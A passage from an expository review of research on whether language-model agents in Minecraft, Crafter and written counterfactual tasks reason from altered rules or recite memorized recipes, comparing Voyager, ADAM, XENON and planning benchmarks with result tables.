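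ADAM was slower than Voyager to make wooden, stone and iron tools in the ordinary game because its experiments take time. Running the experiments in parallel cut the steps it needed from 23 to 12 for a wooden tool and from 68 to 34 for a diamond. The two agents' step counts also measure somewhat different things, since a step in ADAM is a single prepared action, while a step in Voyager can run a program that does several things.

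ADAM also slowed down in the altered game, taking 109 steps to get a diamond instead of 68. An agent that learned every rule from scratch should take about as long in both versions if the two tech trees are equally hard. Either the altered tree was harder or ADAM had been getting some help from GPT-4-turbo's knowledge of the usual recipes. But difficulty alone can't easily explain Voyager's slowdown, because Voyager took about 12 times as long to make a wooden tool under the new rules, while ADAM took only about 1.2 times as long.

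### GPT-4-turbo could learn the new recipes

Some of the best evidence that GPT-4-turbo could do more than recite comes from the same paper. Yu and Lu gave several language models the records from ADAM's experiments, with both ordinary and altered recipes, and asked them to guess what each action required. The models included Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, and versions of it that Yu and Lu had trained on their Minecraft recipe questions. A case counted as a success if ADAM had the right answer after its removal tests.

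| Model | Ordinary recipes | Altered recipes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| GPT-4 | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 34 of 35 | 32 of 35 |
| Llama 2 70B | 23 of 35 | 16 of 35 |
| Llama 2 70B, trained on recipes | 27 of 35 | 15 of 35 |
| Llama 2 13B, trained on recipes | 5 of 35 | 0 of 35 |

GPT-4-turbo did just as well when the recipes contradicted what it had learned about the game in training. The prompt included the items' real names, so a model that could only recite would have answered with the familiar recipe and ignored the records.

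The task is fairly easy, however. For a crafting action, the records show which items the agent used up, and these are the ingredients. The model mainly has to add tools that the action doesn't use up, such as a pickaxe. The measure of success is also lenient, because the removal tests can delete surplus items from a guess. But even before the removals, GPT-4-turbo's guesses contained an average of 0.0 wrong or surplus items with ordinary recipes and 0.1 with altered ones.

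Training the 70B Llama model on recipe questions raised its score from 23 to 27 in the ordinary game. In the altered game, it scored 15 with that training and 16 without it, so the extra knowledge gave it no advantage. The trained 13B model did badly even in the ordinary game, where its knowledge was correct, and it failed every case once the recipes changed.

Yu and Lu conclude that ADAM relies mainly on the language model's ability to reason, not on its prior knowledge. That fits the GPT-4 models well but Llama 2 70B less well, because Llama's successes fell by almost a third when the recipes changed, even without the extra training.

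This makes it less likely that Voyager failed because GPT-4-turbo couldn't set aside the recipes it remembered. The model accepted the new rule when it was given records of what an action really did, whereas Voyager gave it messages based on the old rules. The records cover only one action at a time, though, so this experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4-turbo would reason back from a distant goal. ADAM's three altered runs with iron tools suggest that it could when given the graph.

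### Attempts to build on the test

No one seems to have published a replication of Yu and Lu's comparison. *PillagerBench* (2025), a test in which teams of Minecraft agents compete, reuses the part of ADAM that proposes possible causes, but leaves out the removal tests because they take too long for its short matches. Its agents also receive most of the recipes they need in each scenario's description, so it doesn't test whether Voyager can cope with altered recipes.

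The closest related test uses a different game. *Mars* (2024) changes the rules of a simple open world and evaluates agents in seven versions that depart from common sense to different degrees. The changes affect the terrain, the conditions for survival and what each task requires. According to *WALL-E 2.0* (2025), they change the materials needed to place a table or furnace. Agents have to discover the rules by playing, and both the language models and the reinforcement-learning agents did poorly.

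Those results show that learning new rules through play is hard, but, like Voyager's, they don't show whether an agent fails because it repeats old routines or because it never discovers the new rules.

### A fairer experiment

A better test would give the agent the new rules and then see whether its gathering changes. An experimenter could list the altered recipes in the prompt, correct the error messages, and make sure the crafting function uses the new recipes. Running conditions that give the agent less of this information would also help, since comparing the results would show where an agent goes wrong.

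| Recipes | What the agent is told | If it recites | If it reasons from its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | True error messages | It succeeds | It succeeds |
| Altered | A full list of recipes and true error messages | It gathers materials for the old recipes and fails | It gathers materials for the new recipes and succeeds |
| Altered | True error messages only | It keeps going back to the old recipes | It starts with the old recipes, then changes its plan |
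| Altered | Error messages based on the old recipes, as in Yu and Lu's test | It fails | It probably fails too |

The version with a full list of recipes best isolates planning. The version with only error messages also tests whether the model stops relying on false information, and Lee and colleagues found that language models corrected such errors less reliably than code that used the agent's experience.

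In the ordinary game, making an iron pickaxe from nothing takes three logs. If the wooden pickaxe takes three dirt instead of three planks, as in the invented recipe, the agent needs three dirt and only two logs, which give four planks for the crafting table and four for the sticks. An agent that plans from the new recipes should therefore list dirt before it tries to craft anything. A plan without dirt would mean that the agent hadn't used the new recipe. A third log would prove little, since the agent could use it as fuel.

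Such a test would be easier to run in a text version of the game. The prompt in *BiPACE* shows that an agent in TextCraft can get a raw material with a single command, so a good plan can't fail because the agent didn't find any iron. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) groups TextCraft tasks by how many levels of crafting they involve, from one to four. An experimenter who altered the recipes could use these levels to see whether the agent follows a changed recipe only when it makes the goal item itself, or also when it makes an ingredient several steps earlier.

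Renaming the items would help separate poor planning from interference by old knowledge. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) replaces the commands in a Minecraft crafting task with synonyms, such as "make" for "craft", and with meaningless codes, such as "z3". An experimenter could replace item names in the same way. If an agent can follow an altered recipe when the item is called "z7" but not when it is called "wooden pickaxe", its memory of real pickaxes is probably interfering.

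The altered recipes should also be about as hard to complete as the ordinary ones, with a similar number of steps and materials that are just as easy to find. Otherwise, performance could drop simply because the new game is harder. An experimenter would need roughly 20 to 25 runs in each condition, compared with Yu and Lu's three, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 90% to 50%.

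## XENON: whether agents give up false beliefs about recipes

An agent that reasons from its goal should change its plan when a remembered recipe keeps failing. Voyager was slow to do so in Yu and Lu's altered game, but the error messages may have kept repeating the old recipes. Lee and colleagues studied the same problem with feedback that contained no false recipes and told the agent only whether it got the item after each attempt. A small language model still often repeated its wrong recipes, so XENON uses ordinary code, rather than the model, to correct them.

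### The recipes a small model starts with

XENON's language model is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues asked it what each of 67 items requires. When an answer mentioned an item that wasn't on the list, they asked about that one too, which brought the total to 75.

The model named the right ingredients for 23% of the items, and the right quantities as well for only 8%. It sometimes left out something necessary and sometimes included something unnecessary, and each error affected 57% of the items. About six of the 75 items don't exist in Minecraft. Invented items do more damage than wrong quantities because an agent can never get them or anything it believes requires them. In the model's graph, 23% of the items depended on an invented one.

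Codex, the older model behind DECKARD, named the right ingredients for 66% of a much longer list of items. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is therefore a weak source of knowledge about the game, and an agent that recited its recipes would make little progress.

Before XENON starts learning, Lee and colleagues have it carry out three human-written plans, for an iron sword, a golden sword and a diamond. These plans take it from logs to an iron pickaxe, so it doesn't discover the main line of the tech tree for itself. It still has to learn the recipes for more than 80% of the 67 items.

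### Repeating a recipe after it fails

The simplest remedy for a wrong recipe is self-correction, which means prompting the language model with a description of the failure and a request for a better answer. A diagram by Lee and colleagues shows a model that has failed many times to get an item. The prompt lists what the agent was holding at the time, and the model gives the same requirement for the item as before.

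XENON's appendix prints some of the real prompts. In one, the model had predicted that an iron nugget requires one iron ore and a crafting table, but it requires an iron ingot. The agent had both predicted items, tried to mine a nugget and failed. The prompt also gave the correct requirements for an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and an iron shovel, but the model repeated its first answer exactly.

In another case, the model predicted that charcoal requires eight oak logs. After the agent tried to craft charcoal and failed, the model made the same prediction. Players make charcoal by heating a log in a furnace, so the prediction left out the furnace and fuel.

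These examples are weaker evidence of stubbornness than they appear, because the agent also used the wrong action each time. It tried to mine iron nuggets and to craft charcoal, which no player can do even with the right materials. In the first example, the agent was carrying two iron ingots and could have crafted nuggets from them. The agent could infer from the failure that something in its plan was wrong, but not that the recipe was.

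The model did no better when Lee and colleagues prompted it to explain the failure. It wrote that the agent had no iron ore, although the prompt's inventory listed two, and then chose to mine a nugget again. This looks more like a small model misreading its prompt than one relying on a remembered recipe.

### Deciding whether the action or the recipe was wrong

XENON separates these two kinds of error by counting. For each item v and action a, its action memory records the number of successes S(a, v) and failures F(a, v). The code discards an action for that item when

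F(a, v) ≥ S(a, v) + 2.

An action that has never worked is therefore ruled out after two failures. If an action has worked and its failures haven't ruled it out, the code reuses it without calling the language model. Otherwise, the model chooses from the actions that remain, with up to three similar items and the actions that produced them as examples.

Once the code has discarded all three actions (mine, craft and smelt) for an item, it treats the recipe as wrong and revises it. It also resets the counts, since an action that failed with the wrong materials may work with the right ones.

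The margin of two allows for a controller that sometimes fails to carry out a correct plan. Repeating a failed action can be reasonable for the same reason. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes a text game in which the usual tool, such as a key for a chest, works 80% of the time in the normal world and never in a changed one. A failure looks the same in both worlds. If an agent starts out 99% sure that the world is normal, each failure multiplies the odds of a change by five, from 1:99 to about 1:20, then 1:4, then 5:4. The agent should therefore try the key three times before it switches to another tool.

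### Guessing a new recipe by analogy

To revise an item's recipe, XENON's code uses embeddings of item names to find the three most similar items that the agent has already obtained. It then combines everything those three items require into a new guess. The guess includes one of each tool. For each resource, meaning anything that crafting or smelting uses up, the quantity is twice the item's revision count, so it grows if the agent keeps failing.

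If the count goes above three, the code assumes the item may not exist. It removes the item from the recipes of everything that depends on it and guesses new recipes for those things. The agent can still try to get the item, in case it is real, using eight of every resource it has ever used.

A guess made this way usually contains more than the recipe needs, but it only has to include the right ingredients. When the agent gets the item by crafting or smelting, the code checks what disappeared from the inventory and records that as the recipe. For mined items, it uses a cruder method and records the best pickaxe the agent was carrying. An agent that first mined coal while carrying an iron pickaxe would record that coal requires one.

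XENON's code revises the recipes without using the language model. If XENON recovers from a false belief, that shows the code works, but it doesn't show that the model itself has given up the belief.

### Correcting the recipe for an iron nugget

Suppose XENON starts with the model's false belief about iron nuggets and isn't carrying any ingots. The three similar items are the iron ingot, iron pickaxe and iron shovel from the printed prompt. The revision count starts at one and rises to two at the first revision, so the new guess has four of each resource.

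| What the agent gathers | What it tries | What the code concludes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 iron ore, crafting table | Mining a nugget fails twice | Discard mining |
| The same | Crafting fails twice | Discard crafting |
| The same | Smelting fails twice | All three actions have failed, so the recipe is wrong |
| 4 iron ore, 4 coal, 4 sticks, 4 iron ingots, furnace, crafting table | Mining fails twice | Discard mining again |
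| The same | Crafting works and uses up one ingot | A nugget requires one iron ingot, and crafting is the right action |

Even if the language model suggests the actions in a different order, the agent mines eight iron ore (four to keep and four to smelt) to discover a recipe that takes a single ingot. It learns the recipe by gathering everything that similarly named items required and seeing what the game uses up, rather than by deduction.

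### How many recipes each agent learned

Lee and colleagues tested XENON in three versions of Minecraft. In MineRL, the controller is STEVE-1, which takes images of the game as input and often fails to find or collect things. In Mineflayer, prewritten code mines and crafts more reliably. MC-TextWorld is a text version in which every correct action succeeds at once, so any failure means the plan was wrong.

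The researchers scored each agent by the share of the 67 items for which its learned graph had exactly the right requirements, including quantities. No earlier agent had learned recipes under quite these conditions, so they adapted DECKARD and ADAM and built a self-correcting agent. Every agent started with an empty inventory. The table gives approximate scores after 400 episodes.

| Agent | What it does about a wrong recipe | MineRL | Mineflayer |
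|---|---|---|---|
| XENON | Code revises it by analogy | 60% | 90% |
| Self-correction | The language model revises it | 40% | 40% |
| DECKARD | Keeps the first prediction until it gets the item | 40% | 40% |
| ADAM | Gathers eight of every resource before trying anything new | 10% | 60% |

Asking the model to correct itself therefore did no better than leaving its predictions alone. It also did no better on the 51 items that an agent couldn't have obtained by following the model's first graph. In MineRL, XENON learned 51% of these items, while self-correction and DECKARD each learned 25%.

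### Recipes and actions that contradict the model's knowledge

In MC-TextWorld, Lee and colleagues also changed the rules. For some items they replaced one ingredient with another chosen at random, and for some they changed the action, so that an agent had to mine or smelt something players normally craft. At the strongest setting, the agent's starting knowledge was enough to get 9 of the 67 items, compared with 16 under the ordinary rules.

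The XENON paper tested which kind of correction mattered by having recipes or actions corrected by XENON's code, by the language model, or not at all.

| What corrects recipes | What corrects actions | Ordinary rules | Changed ingredients | Changed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Code | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Language model | Code | 57% | 30% | 57% |
| Nothing | Code | 53% | 13% | 53% |
| Code | Language model | 93% | 93% | 12% |
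| Code | Nothing | 84% | 84% | 12% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that self-correction is ineffective, but the second and third rows suggest it helped somewhat. When the ingredients changed, self-correction raised the score from 13% to 30%, a gain of about 11 items. The model gave up some false recipes, though far fewer than the code did.

Another experiment changed the rules for seven items halfway through a run. The agents learned which items had changed but not what the new rules were. When only ingredients changed, the self-correcting agent relearned 80% of the seven recipes, compared with 100% for XENON and 49% for DECKARD. DECKARD never prompts the model for a new prediction, so an agent could apparently relearn about half of these recipes without one. The self-correcting agent's lead over DECKARD still suggests that a small model can revise many recipes once the changed ones are identified.

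Self-correction failed completely when the actions changed, perhaps partly because of the prompt. One of the prompt's worked examples explains that a player can't smelt a wooden pickaxe and should craft it instead. This is true in Minecraft, but it is bad advice in a game where some of the usual crafting actions no longer work. Voyager's error messages also favoured the old rules.

The altered text game also suits XENON's method. Gathering eight of everything is easy when every attempt to mine succeeds, and the method works as long as the new ingredient is among the resources the agent has already used. XENON's score stayed nearly perfect with a model of 4 billion parameters and only one human-written plan, which confirms that it depended little on the model's knowledge in this game.

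That knowledge was more useful for choosing actions. Lee and colleagues gave the agents the correct recipes and raised the number of available actions from 3 to 45, adding ones such as "harvest" and "hunt". Choosing at random among actions that hadn't repeatedly failed worked well with three actions but became slow and unreliable with many. XENON always succeeded, in about 50 steps, while the same language model without XENON's memory never did. The model's suggestions helped only after code had removed the ones that kept failing.

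In *Mars*, the simpler open-world game with altered rules, changing what tasks require sharply lowered the score of an agent with a skill library like Voyager's. Language models did adapt somewhat better with a different kind of help, a prompt to reflect on how the rules differed from common sense and to explore further.

### The objection to ADAM's supplied items

ADAM learned altered recipes in Yu and Lu's experiment, but Lee and colleagues object that it took a shortcut. They say ADAM began its trials with 32 of every resource it had used before and one of each tool. This amounts to guessing that every recipe requires everything, and it means the agent does not have to decide what to collect. They also point out that experts designed ADAM's order of exploration and that ADAM cannot correct a wrong choice of action.

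Lee and colleagues' comparison with ADAM is not entirely fair either. Their version of ADAM has to gather eight of every resource, including gold, before it attempts a new item. In MineRL, STEVE-1 never collected more than seven units of gold in an episode, so the agent never attempted a new item. A slightly lower requirement might have changed the result. Their description of this version also doesn't mention ADAM's removal tests, which were central to how the original learned.

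As a last resort, XENON also gathers eight of everything, and it runs into the same obstacle. The language model's first predictions for items made with redstone were entirely wrong, and STEVE-1 couldn't gather enough for the last resort to work. XENON learned none of the six redstone recipes in MineRL, but five of the six in Mineflayer.

### Long plans with learned recipes

After the learning phase, Lee and colleagues named a goal item in each episode and measured how often XENON obtained it in MineRL. They compared it with several agents that had the correct recipes from the start, including Optimus-1 and Optimus-2, which plan with much larger models. They took the Optimus-2 figures from that agent's own paper. They also ran Optimus-1 with the same small model as XENON.

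| Agent | Language model | Recipes | All goals | Iron | Diamond | Redstone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XENON | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Supplied | 79% | 83% | 75% | 75% |
| XENON | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Learned | 54% | 46% | 64% | 0% |
| Optimus-2 | GPT-4V | Supplied | 45% | 53% | 13% | 28% |
| Optimus-1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Supplied | 34% | 22% | 10% | 4% |

The two XENON rows show how much false or missing recipes lower its success rate. With learned recipes, XENON made most wooden items more than 90% of the time but failed all 31 attempts at a ladder. With the correct recipes, its success rate for wooden items as a group was 95%, which it couldn't have reached without making ladders, so a wrong recipe probably caused the ladder failures.

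Optimus-1 had trouble using recipes it already had. Its language model writes the whole plan at once, and 44% of its failed episodes involved a plan that left out a necessary item, even though the prompt listed it. XENON prompts the model for one action at a time, and none of its failures with supplied recipes were caused by such an omission.

All these runs took place in a version of MineRL that makes ore appear near the agent. With ore as rare as in the normal game, XENON's success rate for iron items fell to 24%. A planner that always wrote a correct plan succeeded only 27% of the time, and neither obtained a diamond.

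### Whether larger models revise their beliefs

Lee and colleagues tested self-correction of recipes only with models of 4 and 7 billion parameters. In Yu and Lu's experiment, GPT-4-turbo learned every altered rule. But model size isn't the only difference between the experiments, because GPT-4-turbo had records of what each action used up, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B had only reports of failure.

Newer evidence from other games suggests that stronger models can learn rules from feedback. In *More Rules, Longer Lists?* (2026), agents had to discover hidden rules by practice. GPT-6-Luna barely learned from feedback alone, while GPT-6-Sol reached about 78% with two methods that update its notes after every attempt. GPT-6-Sol could rarely guess the rules without feedback, so it must have learned them from it. But it had no familiar rule to give up, so this is an easier test of belief revision than an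 altered recipe.

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, in a game that contradicts ordinary expectations. A red door opens with a blue key and later, without warning, only with a green one. In one version, the agent also has to shut the door and empty its hands before it can lift a box. An agent that relied on the model's expectations solved none of 120 episodes in this version. With the paper's method, which tests possible rules and drops those that fail, the agent solved 62% of episodes before the key changed and 95% afterwards.

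As in XENON, software outside the language model stored and applied the rules. The comparison agent couldn't use any rule it might have learned, so its failures show how misleading the model's expectations were, not that the model would have refused to revise them. A third agent's result is more informative, because that agent kept a memory of earlier events and facts and still solved none of the 120 episodes.

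Other studies find that language models often fail to act on evidence against their assumptions. *Feedback Friction* (2025) reports that failure to take in clear and accurate feedback was the main reason errors persisted across its tasks. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) changed something that an otherwise successful plan relied on. Agents often came across signs of the change but didn't work out the cause and adjust their strategy.

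*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents on one benchmark saw documentation for a command that returns the complete solution. They saw it in over 90% of attempts but used the command in fewer than 7%. This is weaker evidence, since a model might ignore the command to avoid what looks like cheating.

The most capable models may have more trouble noticing what they don't know than using what they learn. *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026) tests agents on Minecraft tasks that require them to discover something and then apply it. The best models succeeded only 26% of the time. Most models struggled mainly to apply knowledge, but frontier models increasingly struggled to identify what they needed to find out.

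One run in *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) shows how this can happen with recipes. An agent using Claude Opus 5 was combining gems in an unfamiliar game. After one failed combination, it noted that it should never combine gems of the third tier, treated its list of recipes as complete and repeated the same plan. In another game in the benchmark, an agent using the same model recognized a flaw in its strategy and changed it. These are single cases, so they don't show how often either happens.

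The false belief about gems came from the agent's own play, not from a guide it had read. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes a similar case in another game, where an agent's notes included the false belief that it had to build towers by throwing blocks instead of placing them. So an agent can persist in a mistake it didn't get from its training text. When a Minecraft agent keeps trying a recipe that doesn't work, an experimenter has to find out where the recipe came from before calling it recitation.

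## Tasks with rewritten rules outside Minecraft

When a Minecraft agent fails under changed rules, the cause may be its plan, its controller, a misleading error message or a rule it had no way to learn. Written tasks avoid most of these complications because an experimenter can state the changed rule in the prompt, check that the model understood it and score the answer directly.

### Changing one assumption

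In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) used this method on 11 tasks. They treat a task as a function f that turns an input x into an output y under background conditions w. If the task is addition, for example, x is a pair of numbers and w includes the convention of counting in base ten. The default conditions are those assumed in most written examples of the task. Wu and colleagues keep f, replace w with a less common alternative, state the alternative in the prompt and compare the scores. A model that has learned the general procedure should do about equally well under both sets of conditions, while one that relies on remembered answers or narrow shortcuts should do worse under the alternative.

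For addition, they changed the number base. In base 10, 35 + 46 is 81. In base 9, a column carries when it reaches nine. The right-hand column, 5 + 6, makes one nine and two units, so we write 2 and carry 1. The left-hand column is then 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, and the answer is 82. The procedure is the same in both bases except for the point at which we carry.

A model might also fail because it missed the new rule. To check, Wu and colleagues asked an easier question whose answer depends on the same rule. For base 9, they asked the model which number comes after a given one (38 is followed by 40). In the chess task, the model had to judge whether the first four moves of a game were legal on a board with the knights and bishops swapped, so for the check they asked where those pieces start.

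The table shows results for GPT-4 with a prompt to think step by step.

| Task | Changed assumption | Usual version | Changed version | Check of the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98% | 39% | 90% |
| Judge whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Predict what a program returns | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 74% | 25% | 91% |
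| Draw logical conclusions | Premises contradict common sense | 99% | 83% | 97% |

In the chess task, GPT-4 always identified the pieces' starting positions on the altered board correctly, but it scored only 54% at judging whether openings were legal. Half of the 400 openings were legal, so guessing would score about 50%, and luck could easily produce 54%. Its 88% on the ordinary board must have depended on something that didn't carry over, such as memory of common openings.

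Base 9 addition gave a more mixed result. GPT-4 got 39% of the sums right, and guessing would almost never produce a correct sum, so it had some grasp of the general procedure. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, its score rose to 88%. Across the 11 tasks, the four models tested mostly did better than chance on the changed versions but consistently worse than on the usual ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in the same model.

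The logic task is the most similar to altering a Minecraft recipe. A prompt stating that a wooden pickaxe takes dirt would also require the model to reason from a premise that its training text contradicts. GPT-4 solved 80 of 81 problems with the original premises and 67 of 81 with the rewritten ones. Wu and colleagues tested gpt-4-0314, the version Voyager used in its original experiments. So Voyager's model could usually reason from a stated rule that contradicted common sense, at least in short written problems.

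### When the changed task is also harder

A lower score on the changed task shows reliance on familiar conditions only if that task is no harder in itself. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to guarantee. Sums in base 9, for example, have slightly more digits on average than sums in base 10.

This problem was central to a dispute about analogies between strings of letters. A typical puzzle changes a b c d to a b c e and asks for the same change to i j k l. The answer is i j k m. In 2023, three psychologists reported that GPT-3 solved such puzzles at least as well as university students on average. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might have read similar puzzles in training. They shuffled the alphabet so that it began x y l k w b f z t n j r q a and made the changes skip a letter. In one such puzzle, if x y l k becomes x y l b, then t n j r becomes t n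 j a, because a comes two places after r in the new order.

With a shuffled alphabet, GPT-3's accuracy fell below 10% on four of the six types of puzzle, while 121 students remained accurate. GPT-3 still did well at removing a repeated letter and at sorting letters, neither of which requires finding a new letter in the shuffled alphabet.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) defend their original study. They argue that the shuffled alphabet adds a separate difficulty, because the solver has to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models are poor at counting. To test this, they let GPT-4 write and run code. GPT-4 wrote code, unprompted, to look up the letters' positions, and its accuracy was then statistically indistinguishable from people's. Without code, it did significantly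 worse than people.

GPT-4 also did about equally well with a second shuffled alphabet that the critics hadn't published, so it can't simply have remembered their puzzles. Its mistakes support the counting explanation too. On ten puzzles that required extending a sequence by skipping a letter, it got nine wrong, all without using code to measure the gap. It used code on the tenth and answered correctly.

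GPT-4 with code matched people but still made 50 errors on 120 puzzles. The two versions of GPT-4 also had different prompts. The version without code had to give only the answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from written reasoning rather than from counting with code.

Hodel and West reply that their students' results contradict the prediction that people would also find the changed puzzles much harder. That doesn't fully answer the objection, since finding a letter's position in a short list is easy for people but may be hard for a language model. The changed puzzles could therefore be harder for the model for reasons unrelated to analogy, even if people find both versions equally difficult.

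*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) offers better evidence against the counting explanation. The GPT models it tested could usually name the letter before or after a given one in a shuffled alphabet, but their accuracy on simple analogies still fell sharply. The models also struggled with number grids, which don't involve a shuffled alphabet, when the empty cell was no longer in the bottom right corner. That change made no difference to people. Neither people nor models did much worse when symbols replaced the digits. The study didn't test models that reason step by step or run code, so its results don't show how much either ability would help.

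Arithmetic adds a similar difficulty in Minecraft. An agent planning an iron pickaxe has to add up planks and sticks, and Leung and colleagues found that language models planned much better when code supplied the totals. If an altered recipe changes those totals, a model could use the new recipe but make an arithmetic mistake, and so appear to be reciting the old one.

### Crafter with different rules

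Tang and colleagues built *Mars* by rewriting the rules of Crafter, a small two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. Crafter has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, placing a table and making an iron pickaxe, and its tech tree runs from wood to stone to iron to diamond. GPT-4 correctly answered 81% of 72 multiple-choice questions about Crafter's rules, so changing those rules could make much of its knowledge of the game false.

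In worlds with changed terrain, trees may grow beside sand and lava may be harmless. In worlds with changed survival rules, cows may attack the player. Changes to task dependencies affect what the player needs and what mining yields. In one world, mining grass yields wood, a table takes two diamonds instead of wood, and the player can mine diamonds by hand. To make a table there, an agent should begin with diamonds, which come last in the ordinary game.

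Tang and colleagues confirmed with code that every achievement was still possible after the changes. Skilled Crafter players earned rewards of 16 to 18 in the altered worlds after five practice episodes. Each achievement is worth one point, with small adjustments for gaining or losing health.

Four agents in the comparison used a version of GPT-4 from early 2024. One, Skill Library, is a simplified combination of Voyager and JARVIS-1. It proposes new tasks, breaks them into steps and stores the plans that succeed. Another, Induction from Reflection, adds a prompt to write down the game's rules after each attempt. The table shows average rewards for these agents and DreamerV3, the reinforcement-learning agent with no knowledge from text.

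| Agent | Ordinary Crafter | Terrain changed | Survival changed | Task dependencies changed | All three changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 7.7 | 7.4 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 0.7 |
| Reflexion | 6.0 | 6.4 | 4.6 | 3.2 | −0.4 |
| Skill Library | 8.0 | 9.5 | 7.9 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Induction from Reflection | 9.0 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 5.6 | 0.1 |
| DreamerV3, trained in each world | 11.5 | 9.3 | 8.6 | 8.8 | 5.1 |
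| DreamerV3, trained only in ordinary Crafter | 11.5 | 5.3 | 6.4 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

Changing the terrain or the survival rules did little harm to the Voyager-like agent, but changing task dependencies cut its reward by about 80%. DreamerV3 scored 11.5 in ordinary Crafter and 8.8 when trained in the world with changed dependencies, so that world was probably somewhat harder to learn. When it trained in ordinary Crafter and then moved to the changed world, it scored only 3.0, mostly because its old habits no longer worked. An agent can therefore keep following an old order of tasks without having read about the game.

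Skill Library also had a problem with its memory. In the world where grass yields wood, it planned to get wood from a tree, accidentally mined grass, and got wood anyway. Because the attempt succeeded, the agent stored the original plan, including its false rule, and reused it. Voyager is less likely to make this exact mistake because it stores the program that ran, not just the plan.

### Stated rules and rules to discover

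Wu and colleagues stated the changed rule, whereas the agents in *Mars* had to discover the changed rules. If a model understands a stated rule and still answers by the old one, it is probably relying on memory, provided the new task isn't harder. Failing to discover a rule is weaker evidence of reliance on memory, because the agent may never have tried the right action, may have misread the result, or may have learned the rule and then planned badly. In Yu and Lu's test of Voyager, the agent also had to discover the altered Minecraft recipes.

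Tang and colleagues also ran ReAct with the true rules in its prompt. They scored its success rates across the 22 achievements using an average that gives more weight to the difficult ones.

| World | Rules left to discover | Rules stated |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Crafter | 8.0% | 11.6% |
| Survival and task dependencies changed | 1.3% | 9.2% |

Stating the rules raised the score in the changed world about sevenfold and closed almost two thirds of the gap between the two worlds. Much of ReAct's difficulty was therefore in finding the rules. Reward rose less, from 1.5 to 4.9, compared with 7.9 in ordinary Crafter with the rules stated. The remaining gap may exist because ReAct still acts on the old rules or because the changed world is harder, and this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

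In the Crafter world with changed dependencies, ReAct's reward fell from 5.0 to 1.8 when the prompt gave false information by describing the game's ordinary rules. This strengthens the case that outdated prompts and error messages contributed to Voyager's failure in the altered Minecraft game.

Some failures look more like recitation. In one, the agent mined a diamond and received coal, but still recorded the usual rule that mining a diamond yields a diamond. GPT-4-turbo made almost no such errors in Yu and Lu's experiment, where it received a clear record of which items each action used up and produced. In *Mars*, the model had to notice the change within a long description of moves, surroundings and health. Even after five episodes, the agent that wrote down rules had found only about 28% of the true ones.

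In another case, the agent correctly noted that a table takes two diamonds, then made a plan that began with mining grass for wood. Tang and colleagues think old knowledge still shaped the plan. The plan isn't entirely wrong, though, because the agent's goal was a wooden pickaxe, which still takes wood, and grass does yield wood in the world with changed dependencies. The agent seems to have used the new rule about grass but forgotten the one about tables.

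### Reasoning models on renamed planning tasks

These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, when most developers had not yet trained models to reason at length before answering. Results have since improved greatly on a related test that changes the names but keeps the rules.

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave language models 360 new planning problems from eight domains, including stacking blocks, delivering packages and pushing boxes around a grid. Each prompt stated the starting situation, the goal, and the conditions and effects of every available action. A Minecraft equivalent would state that mining iron requires a stone pickaxe. The models couldn't use other software, and a separate program checked their plans.

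Corrêa and colleagues then replaced every meaningful name with a random string. The change should not affect a planning program, which uses only the structure of the rules, but a model that depends on recognizing names like "truck" and "package" should do much worse.

| Solver | Solved with usual names | Solved with random names | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
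| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |
| Scorpion Maidu, a planning program | 234 | 234 | none |

The gap between performance with and without familiar names has narrowed a great deal. GPT-4.1 solved a few problems with familiar names and none without them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 of 245 without them and nearly matched a program that had won a planning competition in 2023. Gemini's result also differs markedly from those in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025), which compared nine earlier language models with a planning program and found that even the best models did not plan reliably.

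Gemini 3.1 Pro may have recognized some of the disguised problems. Its written reasoning often identified the box-pushing problems as Sokoban, a well-known puzzle game, from their structure alone. According to Corrêa and colleagues, it identified four of the eight domains in this way and never the other four. Recognition doesn't seem to explain its success, because after the renaming it solved seven fewer problems in the domains it recognized, out of 104, and seven fewer in the other four, out of 141.

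The model wrote much longer reasoning when the names were random, so familiar names still made planning easier. They may have let it recall a known strategy or just been easier to track than random strings.

For Voyager-style agents, the result makes it much more plausible that a current model can work out a long plan from rules in its prompt. It doesn't show what the model would do if those rules contradicted its memory, since the model has no memorized recipe for a random name. No published test seems to have tried recent reasoning models on planning tasks that keep the familiar names but change the rules, as an altered Minecraft recipe does.

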